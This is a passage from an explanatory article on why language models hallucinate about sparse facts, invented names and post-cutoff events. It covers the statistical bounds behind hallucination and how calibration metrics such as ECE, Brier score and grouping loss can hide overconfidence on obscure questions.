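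Where such a gap begins depends on the question. GPT-5 could answer direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but reverse questions for only 74%. With four options to choose from, it did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Putting the opening of the article before a question often produced an answer that the question alone did not. Rewording a question without changing its direction or context made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. A model may therefore recall the link between a band and its bassist when asked about the band, but interpolate when asked about the bassist.

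The gap between "encoded" and "known" comes partly from the definitions, because "encoded" requires only one success out of two, while "known" requires four out of four. Someone who asks GPT-5 a single question is therefore more likely to get a correct answer than the 61.8% suggests. The article text may also let a model work out an answer it hasn't stored, although the researchers tried to remove easily guessed facts.

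A larger reservation is that Wikipedia facts are easier for models to learn, because developers value Wikipedia as training text and other sites repeat much of what it says. The best models had encoded 95–98% of these facts, but that is weak evidence of what they know about the 90% of rivers that have no English Wikipedia article, or about a birthday that appears on one personal web page.

### Names that nobody has used

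An invented name is the extreme case of a sparse region, because no text about it exists. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains 62,411 invented names, generated by a program. For technical terms, the program joined pieces of real words, such as "enteric" and "macromolecule", to make "entermolecule", then put the result into a real term to make "entermolecule chemistry". For names of events, works and places, it combined a common pattern ("Methods in") with a rarer phrase ("Intelligent Human"). It removed the 28% of its 109,573 candidates that occurred anywhere in a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and a further cut kept any one pattern from appearing too often.

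The researchers asked whether each thing exists, what it means, when it began or took place, and where. Any information about an invented thing counted as a hallucination unless the model made its doubt clear. The six models that took the full test are all small and open:

| Model | Exists? | Meaning | Date | Place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
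| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% | 73.3% |
| All six | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 25.1% |

Asking what a thing means produced about twice as many hallucinations as asking whether it exists (33.4% against 16.2%). Jung and Gonen attribute this to the fact that a question about meaning assumes the thing exists, and the models answer as if it does. This can explain only part of the difference, because a question about a date makes the same assumption, and Llama 3.1 almost never made up answers to those. Meanings may also be easier to make up because the parts of a name suggest one.

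Google's larger models showed the same contrast on a sample of the names. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the study, accepted 6% of the invented terms as real when asked directly but explained the meaning of 42%. Its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did slightly better, explaining 37%.

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) tested three models on 100 invented names, such as "Valdora Strait", in the autumn of 2026. They asked each model for a list of facts and told it to return an empty list if it didn't know the subject. GPT-5.4 supplied facts for 22 of the names, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. DeepSeek wrote about 45 statements for each name it accepted. But GPT-5.4 also returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people, all of whom have Wikipedia articles. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes it withhold facts about people.

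### Do invented names stand in for rare ones?

Users rarely ask about invented names such as entermolecule chemistry, so the results matter more if models treat rare real names in the same way, as Jung and Gonen argue. They compared how often eight models abstained on invented names and on real names that occur at most 15 times in the document collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, the two rates had a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.31 for invented and common names. The models also abstained in similar ways for invented and rare names, for example by admitting ignorance or suggesting that the user had meant something else.

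This is good evidence about how readily a model declines to answer. General caution may explain some of the correlation, since the models that declined most often on invented names also tended to decline more often on common ones. But caution alone would have produced a stronger correlation with common names than 0.31.

Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained, so a hallucination rate of 42% on invented terms doesn't show how often models are wrong about rare ones. Any explanation of an invented term is wrong, but a model that explains a real term found in 12 documents may well be right. Gemini 3 Pro recalled most of the rare Wikipedia facts it had encoded.

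The invented names may also be too easy to recognize as invented. Human raters found the invented names of events, works and places less specific than rare real ones (2.6 against 3.6 on a five-point scale), and models were more likely to treat a name as real if it looked plausible. Models could therefore answer questions about obscure real names more often than questions about invented ones. A web search flagged 4.6% of a sample of the invented names as existing, so a few may be real, but excluding those hardly changed the results.

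### After the training cutoff

One gap begins at a model's *training cutoff*, the point at which its training text ends. Without a web search, the model can only guess about later events. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) looked for this point by asking models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news from 2021 to 2025, such as the date of an actor's death. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used a program to find the dates at which a model's average score dropped.

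For xAI's Grok-4, the average stayed near 1.7 until late 2024 and then fell, in line with the company's stated cutoff of November 2024. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell in two steps, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. It declined nearly half the questions about the period in between, so its average there may understate its knowledge. The average for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B dropped in September 2023, ten months before the model's stated cutoff. The models were unreliable when asked for their own cutoffs. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B was off by about two years.

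A stated cutoff can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge may run a few months past it, partly because developers collect some post-training data later. *FutureBench* (2026) judges what each model knows by testing what it can answer on its own, rather than relying on dates.

*LLMLagBench* prompted the models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. For events after each model's last drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32%.

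Changes shortly before the cutoff cause a different problem. Vietnam redrew its administrative map in 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested whether models use the new one. Many answered correctly about the reform if the question named it but gave the old facts if it didn't. On one set of undated questions, 12 of 16 models gave only the old facts in 89–100% of cases. The other four, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, did so in 6–70% of cases, and in 0–38% when the instructions before the question gave a date after the reform. Models probably give the old facts because far more text describes the old map. As with Louis Armstrong's traditional birthday, these errors come from the sources, which in this case are out of date, and not from interpolation.

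### Placing a question before asking it

Users can't see the training text, but they can make a fair guess at how many pages state the fact in question. The subject's fame is not enough to judge by. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about the subject no longer predicted accuracy. For example, many pages give Einstein's birthday, but the rent he paid for a student room may be on two pages or none, so a question about the rent falls in a sparse region despite his fame.

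Other signs are easier to check. A model is more likely to know about a subject that has a Wikipedia article in the language of the question, particularly if many people read the article. Models also tend to do better on questions that start from the article's subject than on those that start from a detail in it. The three models that Giordano and Razniewski compared by subject were strongest on events and scientific concepts and weakest on people. Obscure subjects often share a name with something better known (English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers), so the model may describe the wrong one. Answers about anything that changed in the year or so before the cutoff deserve as much suspicion as answers about later news.

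Users can't predict whether a model will decline to answer just from knowing where its gaps lie. When asked about invented names, models of similar size had average hallucination rates ranging from 7% to 73%. Whether a model's confidence falls where its knowledge does must also be measured separately.

The Pequonnock River in Connecticut is one of the obscure rivers in Braslavski and colleagues' test. Its English Wikipedia article has few readers, so, based on GPT-5's results, Wikipedia would support about half the claims in a description of the river. That share is probably lower for a river with no article.

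## Why a model fills a gap with a plausible answer

GPT-5 could have kept its descriptions of obscure rivers short, but it added claims that Wikipedia often didn't support. False statements in the training text can't be the whole explanation, because *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved that a well-fitted base model would make things up even if every page it learned from were true. The paper also showed how to estimate the rate of these errors by counting the facts that appear only once in the text. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that can answer questions or decline to. The current version of that work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), was published in *Nature*.

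### Predicting text and stating facts

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, even though its software has no information about the lunch. If the same software writes the whole sentence, it makes up the lunch. Pretraining rewards good suggestions, but the probabilities that produce them also produce made-up details like this one.

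A model could easily avoid all errors by answering everything with "I don't know", or by reciting random pages from an accurate training text. But either model would be very bad at predicting pages outside its training text, which is what pretraining optimizes for. The proof therefore has to show that errors follow from predicting well.

Writing one token at a time is not the cause. The probability of a document is the product of its token probabilities, so a model fitted to whole documents at once would have the same problem. (Kalai and Vempala accept that writing token by token may add errors of its own, when a model starts a sentence that it can't finish truthfully.)

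### Writing is at least as hard as judging

The 2025 proof compares writing statements with judging them. It uses a test in which half the statements are true, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in real text, and half are plausible but false, picked at random. Any language model can take this test. The model's verdict on a statement counts as "valid" if the probability that it would write the statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements.

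Mistakes in judging then turn into mistakes in writing. If the model passes a false statement, it gives that statement a relatively high probability and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a true statement, it gives that statement too little probability, and the remainder has to go somewhere. False statements far outnumber true ones, so most of it goes to them. Kalai and colleagues turn this into an inequality:

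error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ.

|V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

For people whose birthdays appear nowhere in the training text, no pattern separates the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The model can do little better than guess whether a given date is right, so its error rate in judging is close to ½. Twice that is about 1, and |V|/|E| is only 1/364, or 2/364 if "I don't know" also counts as valid. A calibrated model that states these birthdays is therefore wrong nearly every time. The same inequality applies to spelling, where a model can learn the patterns. Its error rate in judging spelling is low, so the inequality allows it to write with almost no spelling errors.

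*Calibration* usually means the match between confidence and accuracy. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. In this proof, it means that the statements above the 1/|E| threshold, taken together, appear in the model's output about as often as in real text. Pretraining tends to produce this match. Suppose the model gives the group a combined probability of 70%, but the group makes up only 60% of the text. Scaling down the group's probabilities would improve the model's predictions, so training pushes the total towards 60%, and δ shrinks towards zero.

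### Counting what never appeared

Nobody can count the birthdays that a training text leaves out, but the *Good–Turing estimate*, devised by Alan Turing, approximates their share. Suppose a list of ten birthday statements from the web has four about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about three other people. Three of the ten statements are about someone who appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next statement will be about someone new is 30%.

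If you take a statement off the list at random, there is a 30% chance that the other nine don't mention the same person, because three of the ten statements are about people who appear only once. With millions of statements, the estimate becomes very accurate.

The facts that appear once serve only as a gauge. A model may memorise all of them, and its unavoidable errors concern the facts that never appeared, whose share is about the same. (Real models also miss many facts that they have met several times, as the document counts for BLOOM showed.)

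Kalai and colleagues' bound applies to *arbitrary facts*, under these conditions:

- Each question has one right answer, all the possible answers were equally likely beforehand, and the answer to one question gives no clue to another.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The training text contains no errors, though it may contain "I don't know".
- People ask the model questions in the same proportions as the training text does.

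Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question is answered nowhere else in the training data, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question.

Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then s is 20%, 2/364 is about 0.5%, and the term with N is 1.5%, so a perfectly calibrated base model would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million statements and the same s, the term with N would grow to 12% and the bound would drop to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues leave out the small terms and say that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong.

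The lower bound on the error rate can't be much higher, because there is a calibrated procedure that, with the 100 million statements, would err at most 20.1% of the time. The longer version of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes a similar procedure, which memorises the training facts and repeats them most of the time, and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random.

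The 2024 bound was looser. In its simplest form, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true to false statements. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 82%, which is more than the 20% it is subtracted from, so the bound is uninformative. It is more useful for statements about what someone had for lunch, because the false versions vastly outnumber the true ones. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about who ate what, when, where and why occur only once. In that case, about half of a calibrated model's statements of this kind would be false.

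### What the objections leave standing

More training text doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a larger collection may repeat facts that once appeared a single time, but it also brings in new people and events. Kalai and Vempala note that in many long-tailed collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate pages, which leaves some facts appearing only once when they would otherwise have been repeated.

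The conditions are unrealistic, but relaxing most of them should lead to more false answers. For example, the training text could contain errors or write dates in several ways. Users could also ask about everyone equally often, instead of mostly about the people the web mentions most, and they would then run into far more gaps.

The exception is the condition that nothing hints at the answer. In Kalai and Vempala's version, as *Innovation* (2026) describes it, a model has no reliable signal for telling true statements from false ones outside the text it has seen. This is nearly true of birthdays, but plainly untrue of the native language of a notary from Lyon, which is probably French. The bound therefore doesn't apply where interpolation works well.

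Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on trained models and found that its two main terms, the share of one-off facts and miscalibration, governed the hallucination rate. But the strength of each effect varied so much between models and data sets that they could not settle on fixed coefficients. When they deliberately miscalibrated a model to assign more probability to facts it had learned well, it hallucinated less. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites their simulations as support for the theory's prediction. The theory seems useful for predicting what raises or lowers the hallucination rate, but unreliable for estimating a particular model's exact rate.

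The result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated, though, because it would decline far more often than people do in ordinary text. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated base model learns to decline about as often as its text does, not whenever it lacks the fact. Developers therefore have to address the problem in post-training, where they can give up some calibration to reduce errors, though tests that reward guessing work against them. Even after post-training, DeepSeek-V3 gave three dates for Kalai's birthday.

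The most serious objection is that models also make errors the bound doesn't predict, such as invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get the titles of books and articles wrong, because these appear on authors' web pages, in catalogues and in other people's references. They see no statistical reason for errors about capitals or arithmetic either. Nearly every country's capital appears many times in the training text, so s is close to zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Arithmetic is *systematic*, meaning that a model can work out from rules that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that statement.

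Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself is at fault when it gets a title wrong, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The trigram models of the 1980s are an extreme case of errors caused by a model's limitations. They predicted each word from only the two before it, so after "She lost it and was completely out of", they could not choose between "her mind" and "his mind", however much text they were trained on. DeepSeek-V3 showed a milder limitation when Kalai and colleagues asked it ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3 every time, because it works with tokens and not letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and got the correct answer, 1.

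The theory also doesn't cover failed recall, a common cause of errors about Wikipedia facts. The bound applies to errors about a birthday that was never in the training text, but not to errors about one that the model has stored and can't recall.

### Patterns before people

The bound concerns how many answers are wrong and has little to do with what they look like. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Both are wrong but fit the letters. Claude named an investment fund whose initials don't match.

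*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model picks up such patterns. The researchers invented a population of people, each with a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject, an employer and a home city. They trained a small, 44-million-parameter transformer on biographies of these people, then tested it on new wordings. They also calculated the best score possible for a model that knew how common each birthplace or employer was but nothing about any individual.

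The model reached that score very early in training, then stopped improving for a period almost proportional to the number of people. It started to connect individuals with their own birthplaces and employers only after this pause. The pause may occur because a model needs several biographies of the same person before it has evidence that the birthplace goes with the name.

The attention layers, which control how much the network uses each earlier word, changed at the same time. At first they gave more weight to words that indicate the kind of fact, such as "was born in", than to the name. The weight on names rose during the pause. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model with attention patterns copied from a model that had already passed this stage, the pause disappeared.

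For a person who isn't in the training text, a model can do no better than keep using the overall distribution. This model did so until it began to learn individuals. It then gave specific wrong answers about people it hadn't seen, with too much confidence, though less than it had about people it had learned. A real model may therefore guess more narrowly than the ideal guesser in the theorem, which spreads its probability evenly over all the unseen possibilities.

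In the first few hundred steps of further training to teach it about the strangers, the model lost much of what it had learned about the original people and learned very little about the new ones.

When Zucchet and colleagues made some people appear more often in the text than others, as happens on the web, the pause became shorter, but the model took longer to learn about the rarer people. Their experiment is far simpler than pretraining on the web. For example, no fact in their biographies gave a clue to another, as many facts in a real biography do.

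### Clues in names and questions

When a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have learned where the author was born, or it may only be following a Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, devised a way to tell these apart in three older open models, GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. They applied three tests to each completion:

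1. Is it the right kind of thing, such as a place for a question about a birthplace? If not, the model is just continuing the text.
2. Is it among the model's three likeliest completions for at least five wordings of the question? If not, they class it as guesswork.
3. Could a superficial clue account for it? The answer may overlap with the subject's name, the name may suggest a nationality, or the wording may favour one answer. Models tend to complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because London often follows those words.

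The researchers collected clear cases of reliance on clues by asking about people with invented names, whom the models could not have learned about. Each model still produced more than 8,000 completions that stayed stable when the researchers reworded the question. So a model can give the same answer to many wordings without knowing anything about the person. For clear cases of recall, the researchers kept only correct, stable answers about well-known subjects with no such clue.

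They also checked 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. In 510 cases, the model had probably relied on a clue. In 365 cases, some of which may be among the 510, the subject was so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact. Many of the facts the model seemed to recall were therefore probably interpolated.

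Recall and interpolation also looked different inside the network. Saynova and colleagues scrambled the subject's name, then restored one part of the calculation at a time to see which parts brought the answer back. For recalled facts, the middle MLP layers at the end of the name mattered most, which fits the usual account of how models retrieve stored facts. When the model relied on clues or guesswork, the late MLP layers at the end of the question were critical. These results don't show how often a modern chatbot relies on clues, because the researchers chose clean examples rather than typical ones.

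### The pull of famous answers

If no clue settles the answer, a model may favor a famous name over an obscure one. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested this with 12,210 multiple-choice questions. They kept each question and its right answer the same but varied how well known the wrong options were, measured by Wikipedia page views. On one question, the small open model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici.

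Their most dramatic result comes from a version in which every wrong option is better known than the right one. The 22 open models tested, of up to 32 billion parameters, were right 45% of the time when they chose a little-known option, but only 3% of the time when they chose a famous one. The models' average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59.

The fall to 3% is largely due to the test's design, because the most famous option was always wrong. The unchanged confidence is more informative, because the probabilities did not indicate that nearly all the famous choices were mistakes.

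A fairer comparison uses the same questions with wrong options that are less famous than the right answer. The 22 models averaged 43.3% accuracy with those options and 43.8% with the famous ones, so fame made almost no difference overall. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names were easy to rule out. They also stress that 29% of the errors with famous options disappeared when the options were less famous, but since average accuracy barely changed, roughly as many new errors presumably replaced them.

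The effect is clearer in two larger models from 2025. Famous wrong options lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 64.6% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five of the open models got only 52% right with famous wrong options, even though they had already answered the same questions correctly without any options.

In another version, the right answer was "None of the above", and the other options were one famous name and two obscure ones. The models chose "None of the above" 11% of the time, the famous name 34%, and each obscure name an average of 27.5%. They slightly favoured the famous name over the obscure ones, but they had a much stronger preference for any name over "None of the above".

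Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model can follow a familiar association even when the question rules it out. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that excluded one of them. For example, a description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein but add that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer Einstein because so much text connects him with relativity. With only the two names as options, eight setups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time across 2,925 questions. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

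Hu and colleagues also offer a theorem in which the model chooses the more frequent association. The theorem assumes that the details in the question don't change the odds between the two candidates, which nearly assumes the result. The experiment is better evidence, and it shows that a model can give a familiar but wrong answer even when there is no gap in its knowledge.

### An invented botanist

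Suppose a Norwegian botanist named Solveig Tarvik published papers on lichens in the 1920s. She was born on 9 November 1887 in Vardø, a small town in the far north. Her birth date and birthplace appeared only in a parish newsletter that nobody put online. Someone gives a model her name, her field and the decade of her papers, and asks when and where she was born.

The words "when and where" call for a date and a place, and models learn this pattern long before they learn about individuals. The model usually writes the date in the format common in biographies. Most people who published research in the 1920s were born between about 1860 and 1900, so the model gives years in that range most of the probability, but the question contains no information about the day or month. The name "Solveig" suggests Norway, even if the full name never occurred in the training text. Within Norway, Oslo and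 Bergen appear as birthplaces far more often than Vardø.

The model might answer "14 April 1891, in Bergen". The figures below are made up, but they show how unevenly the parts of such an answer can be right:

| Part of the answer | What it comes from | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | her first name | 95% |
| Bergen | common Norwegian birthplaces | 15% |
| 1891 | the decade of her papers | 4% |
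| 14 April | the form of a date | 1 in 365 |

If the town, year and day are independent guesses, the chance that all three are right is 0.15 × 0.04 × 1/365, or about 1 in 61,000. The model may also assign 1891 or Bergen a higher probability than these figures justify, as Zucchet and colleagues' model did for people who weren't in its training data. If Tarvik had been born in Tromsø in 1879 and the newsletter had printed that, the model would have given the same answer.

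## Measuring calibration where knowledge is thin

Suppose a model names Bergen as Solveig Tarvik's birthplace with 80% confidence. The answer is wrong, but one error doesn't show that the model is poorly calibrated. Checking calibration requires collecting many answers and comparing the model's confidence with how often it is right. The result depends on which questions are included. If most are familiar, average calibration can look excellent even when the confidence on obscure questions is nearly worthless.

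### Three scores

The most common score is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). You sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. In each bin you take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its sign, and then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence is off by 10 percentage points on average. The score changes with the choice of bins, and it comes out too high when there are few answers. A perfectly calibrated model with ten answers in each of ten bins would typically score about 0.10, because the share of right answers among ten varies that much by chance.

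The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Each answer's score is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and a right one scores 0.01. On average, a model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Guessing at random among four options and reporting 25% confidence each time gives an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, which the paper used as its baseline. Five of the models did worse than the baseline,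 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite last at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103.

A quarter of those questions were about things like the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models' confidence on such questions was about 25%, but they were right more often than that, perhaps because some kiosk colours are more common than others.

The third score, *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Pick one right and one wrong answer at random:

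AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ P(the two are tied).

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. Below 0.5, the wrong answers tend to have the higher confidence.

A model can be poorly calibrated and still rank problems usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of resolving 100 open conjectures in geometry. The average estimate was 61.7%, but the model resolved 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513 and the AUROC was 0.714, so the estimates gave some help in deciding which conjecture to try first but none in predicting how many the model would resolve.

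*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulates the opposite failure. Half of the simulated answers were right, so giving every answer a confidence of 50% produced a perfect ECE of zero but an AUROC of only 0.5. Another simulated method based its confidence on how hard each question was and ignored the answer, yet it scored 0.01 on ECE and 0.83 on AUROC. A good pooled AUROC may therefore mean only that confidence separates easy questions from hard ones, and confidence may still be useless for deciding which answers to the hard questions to trust.

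### Where the number comes from

Token probabilities require no extra queries, but many companies don't disclose them, and they can be split between wordings of the same answer, such as "14 March" and "March 14". Any chatbot will state a confidence if asked, but the number is itself generated text. Checking whether repeated answers agree also works without access to token probabilities, though it means asking the question perhaps ten times. This check fails when a model makes the same guess every time, as the models in Saynova and colleagues' study often did about invented people.

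Comparisons between the three have no consistent winner:

- Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked small open models for people's birth years. For Mistral-7B, the squared calibration error of agreement-based confidence was about a hundredth of that of stated confidence.
- Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested the small open model Llama 3 8B on PopQA. Token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence (an ECE of 0.44 against 0.53) but worse for picking answers. Of the 45% of answers with the highest token probability, 61% were wrong, compared with 57% when stated confidence did the picking.
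- Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gave multiple-choice questions to seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In English, the two were about equally well calibrated, but token probabilities ranked the answers better (an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.71).

Asking a model to state its confidence can also change its answer. On Grimbly's African-language questions, the prompt that asked for a stated confidence and the prompt used for token probabilities produced the same answer only 73% of the time. A calibration figure therefore means little without the prompt and the source of the confidence.

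### One thousand questions at 87.5%

Consider a test with 900 familiar questions and 100 obscure ones, in which a model gives every answer the same confidence:

| | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 855 | 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 points too low |
| Obscure | 100 | 20 | 20% | 87.5% | 67.5 points too high |
| All | 1,000 | 875 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0 |

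The expected calibration error (ECE) is zero because all the answers fall into one bin, where underconfidence on 900 questions cancels overconfidence on the 100 obscure ones (900 × 7.5 points = 100 × 67.5 points). But someone who asks only obscure questions gets four wrong answers out of five, each marked 87.5% confident. The zero ECE also depends on this mix of questions. If half were obscure, accuracy would be 57.5%, and the same model would be overconfident by 30 points.

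Statisticians call this hidden error *grouping loss*, because it arises when questions with different chances of success share one confidence. Chen and colleagues use a formula that splits a score such as Brier into three parts:

Brier = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

Calibration loss is the squared gap between a confidence and the average accuracy of the answers given with that confidence. It is zero here. Grouping loss is the average squared gap between that accuracy and each question's own chance of success, here 0.9 × 0.075² + 0.1 × 0.675², or 0.0506. The remaining 0.0588 is irreducible, because even someone who knew the two rates, 95% and 20%, couldn't say which answers would be wrong. The three terms add up to the Brier score of 0.1094.

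If the model reported 95% and 20% instead, the grouping loss would disappear and the AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.81. But the AUROC within each group would still be 0.5, because all the obscure answers would have the same confidence, as would all the others.

Chen and colleagues found something similar when they asked Mistral-7B the birth question about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by the agreement between its answers. Over the whole set, confidence was close to accuracy. The match was worse for people with few links to their Wikipedia pages, and it was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all the Indian and Chinese people. The estimated grouping loss was still small, far below that of the example above. But that estimate is only a lower bound, and it averages over everyone, so poor calibration for a group that makes up a small part of the test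 has little effect on it.

### Correcting each group

Ordinary recalibration can't remove grouping loss because it adjusts all answers with the same confidence in the same way. If it corrects 87.5% to 80%, every answer that had 87.5% gets 80%.

Chen and colleagues therefore used a program to sort the questions into eight groups by the activity they produced inside the network, and recalibrated each group separately. On questions about who composed a song, ordinary recalibration of Mistral-7B cut the calibration loss from 3.84 to 0.18 (both multiplied by 100), but the grouping loss rose slightly, from 0.95 to 1.14. Recalibrating each group separately reduced the estimated grouping loss to zero. The method had no advantage on open-ended questions, and it needs thousands of questions with known answers.

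*Multicalibration* is a more demanding standard, which Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied to language models. They give the example of a model that is asked for the capitals of US states and for citations of theorems in functional analysis. It could be perfectly calibrated overall while being underconfident about capitals and overconfident about citations. Multicalibration requires that confidence match accuracy at every level p inside every group g:

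average of (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0, over the answers in g with pᵢ = p.

The groups can overlap, so a question may be about mathematics and also need only school knowledge. The basic algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest average error, weighted by the number of questions in it. It then shifts the confidences there by that average error and repeats the process until no large error is left. In the thousand-question example, it would raise confidence in the familiar answers to 95% and lower confidence in the obscure ones to 20%.

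Two things limit its value for sparse regions. First, the corrections depend on the answers in each cell, and a cell for one group at one confidence level may contain so few that the algorithm fits noise. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this problem by using larger, overlapping cells. Second, the guarantee is weaker for smaller groups. In practice the algorithm stops once the average squared error in each group is below α divided by the group's share of the data, where α is a tolerance the user sets. With α = 0.001, the typical error can be as large as 10 points in a group that makes up a tenth of the data, but 32 points in one that makes up a hundredth. Deliberately collecting more questions from small groups would strengthen the guarantee where it is most needed.

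### Accuracy falls faster than confidence

Language models' confidence usually falls on harder questions, but less than their accuracy does. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. People show the same *hard-easy effect*, and the simplest explanation is that difficulty affects accuracy directly but is only loosely related to confidence.

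In one of their tests, a model can answer every question only by interpolating. The model has to guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they have reached, then estimate the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Nobody could know the answer, but US life tables give the exact odds. The models' average estimate of their chance of being within one year was 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%.

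Michael and colleagues also measured how much overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence fell as much as the chance of a correct answer did, and a slope of 1 means that confidence hardly changed. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, had a slope of 0.996. The average was 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models. A model can therefore give an interpolated answer with sensible confidence, at least when the pattern it relies on also indicates how likely the answer is to be right.

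The odds that an answer is right are harder to estimate for facts about particular people and things. Zong and colleagues compared the most popular third of PopQA with the least popular third, measured by Wikipedia page views. They told the models that a right answer earned a point and a wrong one lost a point, and required a best guess whenever a model declined to answer.

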